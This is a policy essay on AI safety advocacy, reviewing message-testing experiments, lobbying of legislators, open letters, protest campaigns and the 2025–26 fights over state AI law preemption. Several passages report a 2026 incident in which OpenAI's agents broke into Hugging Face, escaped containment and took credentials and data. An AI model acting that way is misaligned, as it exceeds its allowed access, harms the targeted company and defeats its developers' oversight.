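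Hoes and Gilardi had one group of people read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks from AI, while another group read about immediate harms and a third read about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a consistent *New York Times* style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

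The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely.

| Rating of immediate harms after existential headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
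| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 supports the fear of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so even if no headline had any effect, they could expect three or four results to pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. After they corrected for this, the −0.42 narrowly missed the threshold (*p* = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The only clear effect left in the table is the rise of 0.18 in the first experiment, which goes against the idea of distraction.

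These experiments are good evidence that a reader can worry about both kinds of harm. But a reader can rate one harm highly without rating the other lower, while a legislative committee with time for only one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes in its review of the research that Hoes and Gilardi leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A critic can accept all their results and still object to a government that sets up an institute for catastrophic risk but no office for algorithmic discrimination.

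### Victims, speakers and parties

Extinction also came last in a preregistered British experiment in March 2026. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Seismic used a different method in a different country, so the similar results on extinction are fairly persuasive. The results on jobs are less consistent. Seismic also didn't test an environmental theme, so its top message was never compared with the one that did best in Britain.

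A theme's score also depends on how a message tells the story. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that gave each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia one of several stories about AI harms. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than statistics did, apparently because people found them more vivid. This helps explain why messages about children work. It also suggests that a warning about catastrophe would do better if it featured one identifiable person, though that is hard to do when the warning is about everyone dying.

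Optimistic messages about AI can reduce support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American participants a positive account of AI's effects on the environment. Those participants became more hopeful about these effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. A company that advertises AI as a way to cut emissions may therefore weaken support for safety rules without mentioning safety.

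The messenger also matters, but the evidence is thinner. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how AI bills passed in American states between 2019 and 2022. Sponsors kept bipartisan support by relying on academics and other speakers whom neither party distrusted, and by placing AI in policy areas where the parties weren't already fighting. This support weakened as AI became tied to issues associated with one party and as proposals became stricter.

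Jacobson and her colleagues didn't run an experiment, and only 129 of the 7,355 state legislators they invited took their survey. Their case studies covered only bills that passed, so they can't show whether failed bills had used the same tactics. Still, advocates should expect a message about inequality to sound Democratic even before it mentions any policy. A company's name may also suggest a party. The chief executive of the Harris Poll told The Washington Times (2026) that the AI firms in its survey, apart from Anthropic, had "all shifted to the right".

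However, political party may not be the best way to divide an audience. *UK Compass* sorts British adults into six mindsets about AI and reports that these are better than any single demographic trait at predicting how people respond to a message. A campaign that tests only for differences by age, sex or income could miss the people who will react badly.

### Everyday harms or a plain warning?

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will "spill over" into laws that also reduce catastrophic risk, though they don't claim that chatbots are a greater danger than extinction. For example, a scandal over teenagers' suicides could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection. A regulator that had learned to enforce these rules for chatbots could later apply them to more dangerous systems.

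John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". McCoy, of Humans First, thinks people who turn out over jobs or surveillance may well believe in the larger danger too. He also expects Congress to pass some AI law eventually, and thinks whoever has organised by then will shape it.

Leicht thinks this approach will win the wrong laws. As a movement takes on more causes, it can most easily trade away the one that is hardest to explain, and the demands that draw crowds don't necessarily make good policy. Trippenbach and colleagues concede part of this, warning that a campaign about children could end with age limits or parental controls for chatbots, which might calm the public without giving any regulator new powers over frontier models.

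One way to predict whether a message about another AI issue will also help with catastrophic risk is to ask whether its remedy would have applied to the agent that broke into Hugging Face. An age limit or a wage guarantee for displaced workers would not have applied, but mandatory outside checks on how developers contain their agents might have. A campaign about children can therefore help with catastrophic risk if its bill covers the developer's testing as well as the child's account.

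Researchers could also measure the spillover directly by showing a random half of participants a message about children, then asking everyone about two bills, one on age limits and one on testing frontier models. If the message raised support only for age limits, that would count heavily against the side-road theory. Seismic's test didn't include such a question.

Another objection is about honesty. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the AI safety field's stated motives, especially when its actions look like a bid for power. An advocate who talks about children in public and extinction in private makes that suspicion worse. Once a journalist or lobbyist points out the difference, the audience has reason to doubt what the advocate said about children too.

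The objection applies to people who present someone else's concern as their own, not to everyone who talks about everyday harms. A parent who campaigns against dangerous chatbots is saying what worries them, and Sherman is open about his main concern. One solution is for safety advocates to support parents' groups openly and let the parents speak for themselves.

Some advocates go further and argue that a warning has to be stated plainly to be believed. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in a 2025 essay that if someone who expects a catastrophe mentions it with embarrassment, or hides it behind a milder worry, listeners will reasonably conclude that it isn't serious. A legislator also seems unlikely to vote for something as drastic as a halt after hearing only about homework and electricity bills.

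A survey at a Harvard book event gives this view weak support. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk and a two-sided conversation. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates most. But the 89 respondents had chosen to spend an evening on the topic, and their median estimate was already high. A plain warning might persuade people who listen for an hour but not people who see one sentence on a phone.

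If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that people ignore dangers without a familiar example, the 2026 Hugging Face breach should have made loss of control easier to talk about. Their test took place nine months before the breach, and none of its themes was about an agent that escapes without killing anyone, so its low score for existential risk is poor evidence of how a message about the breach would do. But the breach has no victim like the ones in the more persuasive stories. The agents took credentials and data from a company, and few people can picture themselves in its place.

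Violence has made the extinction message riskier to use. The man police arrested for the April attack on Altman's home had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack, and the crime doesn't show that the argument about extinction is wrong. But it makes the "doomer" label more damaging and gives advocates a strong reason to pair every warning with something lawful that a frightened person can do. Careless wording has hurt advocates before. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories.

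The best choice for safety advocates now is probably to lead with the escaped agents and say openly that worse could follow. Advocates who do this hide nothing, and the remedy they propose fits the danger. They still need to test whether this message moves people as much as messages about jobs or children do.

### How to judge a message test

A good test compares people who saw the message with similar people who didn't. The Harvard survey had no comparison group, so some of the shift may have come from people giving the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Randomly assigning people to the two groups solves most of this problem, because the groups then differ only by chance and by what they read.

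When a test finds no effect, researchers also need to show that it could have found one. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a way to do this. The experiment compares packets of articles that describe AI in human-like or plain language, and adds a "Doomsday" packet about severe, large-scale risks. If even that packet didn't change anyone's views, the researchers would know that a single reading session was too weak a test.

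Campaigns need people to act, so a good test should measure what people do. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, AI chatbots tried to change both opinions and behaviour. In one case they raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. The message that changes attitudes most may therefore be the wrong one for a petition drive. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, the registration of an American trial that ran from August to November 2026, describes a more demanding measure. Participants think about AI from the standpoint of a particular identity, such as their economic one, and then divide $100 in donations among four organisations.

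Measuring behaviour takes large samples because few people act. If 10 per cent of people sign a petition without seeing the message, researchers need about 1,770 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 13 per cent. With 200 in each group, they could reliably detect only a doubling to 20 per cent. Social Change Lab's original funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted for about 1,600 participants and eight conditions, which allows at most 200 per condition. The lab's British trial was more than twice as large. More than a quarter of its participants signed a real petition, but that overall share doesn't show which story moved them.

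A message's effect also has to last, because a bill can take a year to reach a vote. Most message tests measure opinions only minutes after people read something. Researchers can survey the same people again after several weeks, without repeating the message, and see how much of the difference between the groups remains. They should also check whether more people dropped out of one group than another. If people who were annoyed by the message skip the second survey, its effect will look more durable than it is.

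Finally, voters will hear from the other side. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that opposing frames of similar strength largely cancel out, but that people who hear them weeks apart often side with the more recent one. A test should therefore show a random half of each group a rebuttal, such as the claim that safety rules will let China take the lead in AI.

Suppose that 50 per cent of people support a bill without any message. Message A raises support to 60 per cent, but it falls to 51 per cent once people see an opponent's rebuttal. Message B raises support only to 56 per cent, but it stays at 55 per cent after the rebuttal. A campaign that expects a well-funded opponent should use B, even though A would do better in an ordinary test, where people don't see the rebuttal.

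## Choosing between elite persuasion and public pressure

Elite persuasion means that safety advocates directly convince the officials, experts and company leaders who decide AI policy. Public pressure means getting voters, members or customers to demand a policy, so that decision-makers who refuse expect to lose votes or business. Either approach can win a lot of attention, and even public statements of agreement, without changing policy.

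### The letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the early signers, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The letter made AI risk front-page news, but no developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

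In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was easy to sign because it didn't commit them to any action. It was still useful to officials, since a minister who worried publicly about extinction could now quote the people building the technology.

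Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met those three company heads the same month and announced an international summit about a week after the statement. The statement may not have caused the summit, because his government had already promised £100 million for a team to study advanced models. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration wasn't binding, but Britain turned its team into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which hired researchers from the leading laboratories and began testing their models.

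Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts the institute among the successes of the "inside game". The others include President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made developers report on their most powerful models, and the testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. Safety researchers at AI companies also won a larger share of computing power for their work. Critics call some of this "safetywashing", because a company can point to its safety research while still racing to build more powerful AI.

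Advocates won most of these policies quickly, within a year or so, but also lost some of them quickly. Trump rescinded Biden's order when he returned to office, and the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of its law. Britain's institute survived under a new name, the AI Security Institute, perhaps because it had staff and a budget of its own by then.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, tried persuading legislators one at a time. Its staff emailed legislators they had never met, explained the danger of superintelligent AI in a meeting, and asked each one to support a public statement. Leticia García Martínez, who led many of these meetings, described them in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). By May 2025, ControlAI had briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and devolved legislatures, most of whom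 knew AI mainly from occasionally using a chatbot.

By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had signed, including a former AI minister and a former defence secretary. These two counts come from different dates, so they don't give a success rate. Still, more than 100 signatures is a lot for a team of about three people. Warnings about extinction do worst in tests of short messages, but they seem to have worked on legislators who heard them explained over a whole meeting.

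The statement asked ministers to deliver the binding rules on the most powerful models that Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto. The government's AI bill was still stalled in mid-2026. The House of Commons has 650 members and the House of Lords roughly 800, so even if every signer sat in Parliament, they would make up only about 7 per cent of the two houses. AI companies and their allies have also outnumbered other groups in ministerial-level meetings by almost nine to one.

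ControlAI therefore has attention and stated agreement but no law. Its signers could become valuable if ministers introduce a bill and need votes or amendments, so the campaign hasn't necessarily failed. But ministers control the timetable, so one cabinet member would probably help more than another fifty backbenchers.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. They were especially worried about automated AI research, in which models do much of the work of building their successors. The letter explains that they turned to a government because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

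The letter had powerful supporters from the start. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory among the signers. OpenAI and Anthropic told CNN that they agreed with the general idea, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). By 6 October, 1,386 people had signed.

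Careful wording made the letter easier to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that its signers ask governments to prepare for a slowdown without asking for one now, and that it avoids the word "pause". An employee could sign without deciding whether the danger had already arrived. Mowshowitz is right that this was skilful, but it also means that we can learn little from the signatures about which law the signers would accept.

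In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Of these proposals, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators.

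He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about technical research, but the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was also meant to allow time to build institutions, which didn't depend on better models. Legislators could have spent the time writing audit rules, for example.

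Some company practices changed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed. On 30 November, Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* reported that evaluators had started work at Anthropic. The company had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had just gone public, and its shares rose more than 10 per cent that day after falling the week before, so investors don't seem to have punished the delay.

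Amodei now wants Congress to let the government halt development of dangerous models. He also wants to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one. But he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

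Casar has a point, because competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have already been sued over claims that they illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the September accord might help, since it says the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, but nobody knows whether a court would treat that as permission. Advocates have convinced several of the industry's most important people that AI may need to slow down, but those people still can't arrange a slowdown without a government, and so far the government has given them only a voluntary accord.

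### From PauseAI to Team Human

In a 2024 survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's biggest mistakes, the main complaints were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. PauseAI, founded in 2023, was an early exception. It recruits ordinary members and has held small protests. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

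PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project did not go ahead. PauseAI has sometimes been better at winning support from legislators than at drawing crowds. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed its letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety reporting.

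Other activists wanted something harder to ignore than a one-day protest, and in September 2025 a handful went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He later organised Stop the AI Race, the March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long treated persuading the public as a distraction, but in September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Readers could pledge to join a march on Washington that would go ahead once 100,000 people had signed up. Although the book became a bestseller, the pledge had only a little over 1,000 signatures in 2026.

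The book may have mattered more in private. Transformer reports that Yudkowsky and Soares met Bernie Sanders at their Berkeley offices in February 2026. Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence in September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version, which would make a new Department of Artificial Intelligence the regulator and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Sanders was already hostile to the AI companies, so the meeting may have changed little. But if it did help, Yudkowsky and Soares got their largest political result by persuading one senator, even though they had turned to the public.

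Other researchers also turned to public communication. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI might escape human control. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the field now had plenty of such research and needed people to explain it. He appears in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the danger. The trailer had 5.8 million views by April.

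Team Human began on 3 October 2026 with an even larger potential audience. More than 60 online creators, including the science presenter Mark Rober, asked their followers to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* claims that these creators have more than 300 million subscribers in total. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this figure is not a count of separate people or of signatures. Rober alone has 83 million subscribers, and many people follow several of the other creators.

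| Action | People who took part | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI protest, London, February 2026 | About 300 | A pause in development |
| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, March 2026 | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | A pause if every company joins |
| Pledge to march on Washington, 2026 | A little over 1,000 | An end to the race to superintelligence |
| *The Human Statement*, September 2026 | 340,000 signatures | "Meaningful human control" |
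| Team Human, October 2026 | No total published at its launch | A global slowdown by treaty |

*The Human Statement*, promoted by the campaign group Ekō, has many signatures partly because hardly anyone could object to it. Team Human asks for something more specific. If one in a thousand of its creators' subscribers signed, and no two creators shared a subscriber, it would collect about 300,000 signatures. That would be a respectable petition, but a member of Congress still couldn't tell from it how those people vote.

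Team Human also says that the heads of all four leading AI companies are now calling for a slowdown. This overstates what they have said. Altman told an interviewer in July that the industry "may have to" pace itself, and Musk doubts that research will slow at all. A campaign that treats a cautious remark as support for a treaty lets executives look helpful without committing to anything.

### Leicht's case against a movement

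Anton Leicht published his case against building a public movement two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. He expects other causes to capture such a movement, because few people would join over loss of control alone and organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies. The movement would then drift toward the recruits' causes, and politicians could satisfy it with an AI law that does nothing about dangerous models.

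Leicht also worries that a movement built by safety funders will look like astroturf, meaning manufactured support passed off as spontaneous. He thinks 99 senators rejected the moratorium on state AI laws because they believed the opposition voiced by Steve Bannon and Marsha Blackburn was genuine. If safety groups had spent the previous months organising the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have traced angry calls to a few donors.

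A senator who hears from 5,000 people treats them as a sample of a much larger group who feel the same way but didn't call. The callers' own votes matter less to the senator than the views of that larger group. People recruited by a campaign can still vote, but they aren't a good sample, and their calls may lead the senator to doubt people who called on their own.

Leicht's last worry is that opponents will blame researchers for what protesters say. Most people know little about AI safety, so the most visible protesters will define it for them, and opponents will easily link researchers to every careless speech when the same donors fund both. Leicht would rather see separate groups that speak for a real constituency on a narrow issue, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

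Alex McCoy, who expects Congress to listen to whoever has organised, calls this attitude "anti-politics". He says good arguments will never outweigh the industry's money unless advocates ally with people who have power of their own. No one can prove that a mass movement works before building one, but Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to talk about AI safety, says people in the field won't try anything without proof that it works.

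Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks that experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. She has more sympathy for the fear that a popular campaign would polarise the issue. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, points to the campaign against the slave trade, which combined work in Parliament with mass support. But that campaign took 20 years from the founding of its committee to the 1807 Act, and many safety advocates don't think they have 20 years.

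### How the arguments fared in 2026

Leicht was right that other causes would attract more energy. In November, voters restricted data centres in dozens of places, which does little to reduce catastrophic risk. But safety advocates didn't start the opposition to data centres, and they couldn't have prevented it by staying out of popular politics.

The campaigns they did start have mostly kept to their demands. One Team Human creator signed because of misinformation and another because of the environment, but both endorsed the same slowdown. PauseAI's American branch accepts members with any motive as long as they support its proposed solutions. This is only weak evidence against capture, because nobody has yet tempted either group with a concession on another issue. Sanders' bill starts from a threshold of 10^25 operations, the number Leicht had used as an example of an outdated demand. Unlike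 the demand he imagined, the bill lets the head of the new department change the threshold every year.

Marc Andreessen has already made the expected accusation of manufactured support, blaming "unaccountable dark money" for the publicity about AI risk. He could cite Team Human as evidence, since the Center for AI Safety supports the campaign and will deliver its signatures to legislators. The creators received no payment for joining, but the centre has separately sponsored some of their videos about AI safety. Team Human discloses this itself, which is much better than leaving it for an opponent to find.

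There is little sign so far that the accusation has lost advocates any votes in Congress. It is also harder to make against an election than against a petition, because opponents can't dismiss a town's ballot on a data centre as the work of a few thousand paid callers.

Experts' credibility held up as well. After the protests and the April attack on Altman's house, more than 1,000 employees still signed a letter about losing control of AI, and Josh Hawley's panel invited the head of METR to testify. But the Hugging Face breach may have hidden some damage to that credibility, because senators who had just learned about escaped agents needed someone to explain them and may have been less selective about whom they invited.

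McCoy's prediction has come true locally, where organised residents beat much richer companies, but it remains untested in Congress. The three chip bills are the measures closest to passing there, and committee leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI support them. The bills got that far without a mass movement, and they mostly concern China.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared Americans' opinions on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what the US government then did. Once they accounted for what wealthy Americans and organised groups wanted, average citizens' views had almost no effect. This finding weakens Leicht's argument more than McCoy's, because Leicht counts unorganised public support as one of the safety field's two great assets.

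Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich won only slightly more than half the time. So ordinary voters often get the policies they want, but it is hard to tell whether they or richer Americans caused those policies to be adopted.

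The biggest political change of 2026 followed an accidental breach. It gave Amodei one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown and led members of both parties to propose new controls within days. It helps to have persuaded elites and built public pressure before such a moment, because legislators need a workable proposal and a reason to think that voters will remember it.

### What a radical flank does to moderates

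A movement's most extreme members can help or harm its moderates, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this effect in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. In each experiment, everyone read about the same moderate group and a second group in the same movement, and the researchers varied how radical the second group was.

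In the experiments, participants supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The contrast made the moderates look less extreme, so participants identified with them more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect. If the experiments are a good guide, advocates who hope to make an audit law look mild to the public won't succeed just by demanding a ban on superintelligence. Legislators who have to bargain over a bill might react differently.

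A study of real protests found a similar but smaller effect. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), by Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, reports a survey of about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, and rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else that week could have caused part of the change. It also found no matching rise in support for climate policies.

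Social Change Lab gives a similar account of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The group was unpopular with the public and declared its own campaign a failure. But insulation got far more attention, and more moderate organisations then made progress on it.

Violence is wrong, and none of this makes it a sensible tactic either. The experiments measured what people thought of an unfamiliar group a few minutes after reading about it, not how they voted. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied how protests by Black Americans in the 1960s affected votes. He used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics, to estimate the effect of the violent protests of April 1968. Those protests probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters toward the Republicans, enough to decide that year's presidential election.

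Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when people clearly distinguish the two. He doubts that this will happen in AI safety, because the two often share donors and social circles. He is probably right, since most people can tell Friends of the Earth from Just Stop Oil, but few could name even one AI safety organisation. An outrageous act by radicals is therefore more likely to damage the whole field's reputation than to make its moderates look good.

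### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home early on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days police also arrested two people over shots fired at the house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to the 20-year-old.

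The man had reportedly posted in the public chat group of PauseAI, which said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while some social media users outside the field cheered. Those comments got a lot of attention, but a few jokes on Reddit and Instagram don't measure public opinion. Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist. PauseAI and the activist's reported group, Stop AI, both condemned violence then too.

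No published survey has measured whether the April attack changed anyone's view of AI safety or its advocates, so claims that it discredited the movement, or drew useful attention to it, are guesses for now. Polls from later in the year can't isolate the attack's effect, because the breach, the senators' investigations and an election all came in between. A pollster who was already interviewing people that week could still compare the answers given just before 10 April with those given just after.

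Transformer suggests that lawful organising may prevent such attacks by giving frightened people something else to do. It notes that climate activists have warned of disaster for decades without much violence against oil executives. The comparison is encouraging but doesn't prove much, since few climate activists expect everyone to die within a few years. PauseAI and several other groups forbid members to break the law. This rule is clear, but it also excludes peaceful civil disobedience, such as the sit-ins of the American civil rights movement.

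### When each route works, and how to tell that it isn't working

Elite persuasion works best when one person can do what the advocates ask without losing much. Sunak could create an institute, and Amodei could let in evaluators and delay a model by six weeks. Persuasion works badly when the person agrees but can't act alone, like a British backbencher or a chief executive who expects rivals to carry on. Advocates then need someone who can bind all the rivals at once, usually a government.

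An elite campaign is in trouble if it gains signatures only by weakening its request. Another bad sign is that no signer has given anything up. Advocates can check this by asking each supporter for a dated commitment, such as a vote or a delay in training. They should also ask what would remain if the official who helped them left office. If only a policy that a successor could cancel alone would remain, they need a law, a budget or supporters outside government to protect it.

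Public pressure works when people can do something that has consequences. In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, collected more than 600,000 signatures for a California ballot measure on data privacy. The legislature passed a privacy law within a week so that he would withdraw the measure. The signatures had legal force because they would have put his measure, which was stricter than the law, before voters. *The Human Statement* has collected more than half as many signatures, but no legislator has to act on them.

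Public pressure also needs a demand specific enough that officials can't substitute something else. Opponents of a data centre can see whether the town has blocked it, but people who want "human control of AI" can't easily tell whether a new law provides it, so experts have to say publicly which bills would.

A popular campaign is probably failing if it has so few participants that it reports views and subscribers instead. The march on Washington is a clear case, with about 1 per cent of the pledges it needs. It is also a bad sign if public concern about AI rises but the same few hundred people keep coming to the protests, or if organisers can't name a politician who has changed position because of the campaign.

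## Assembling a coalition that can pass a law

People who dislike the same bill can defeat it together without agreeing on anything else. To pass a law, they have to agree on one text, which usually means each partner gives up something it wanted and opponents get something too. In 2025 safety advocates belonged to an alliance that was very effective at stopping a bill, but it is much less certain that the same partners could accept a bargain.

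### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by one vote, with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the clause to fit the Senate's rules, which allow only budget matters in such a bill. His version would have required states to suspend their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new federal infrastructure money.

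The opponents had little in common. Forty attorneys general from both parties wanted to keep enforcing their states' laws, and 17 Republican governors objected to Washington taking over a state power. Parents' groups defended laws on online harm to children, and Tennessee's musicians defended a 2024 state law against AI imitations of their voices. Unions wanted states to be able to regulate how employers use AI. Populists such as Steve Bannon thought Congress was granting technology companies an amnesty. Safety advocates feared losing the state bills on frontier developers, because Congress had passed nothing comparable.

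Marsha Blackburn, who represents those musicians, decided the outcome. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws protecting children and performers unless they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said companies could claim this about almost any law. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying the provision could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing an amendment to remove it. Every senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted for the amendment early on 1 July.

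The margin makes the alliance look stronger than it was, and it doesn't mean that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the clause, only four Republicans were needed for a majority. Once Blackburn had changed sides, the clause's supporters expected to lose and had no reason to go on record for it. Cruz himself voted to remove it.

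Blackburn also said Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media's duties to minors. Her later bill against "Regulatory Interstate Chaos" confirms that she doesn't object to a single federal standard as such. Safety advocates who counted her as an ally against preemption had her support against only one version of it.

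### An order that needs no vote

The moratorium's supporters tried again. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025, Republicans in Congress were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They failed to get it into that year's defence bill, so Trump acted without Congress.

Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December, set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. A state whose AI rules count as "onerous" also loses access to part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal regulation would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's original AI Act.

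Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. The order did not repeal any state laws, and the task force still has to persuade judges. But a lawsuit or a lost grant can make a legislature reconsider a law before any judge rules. Colorado replaced its act while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending, though it is unclear how much the suits contributed.

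Officials can also pressure a legislature directly. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican senator in the June primary and won by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent. Republican primary voters didn't punish him for defying the White House, though local issues may explain his win.

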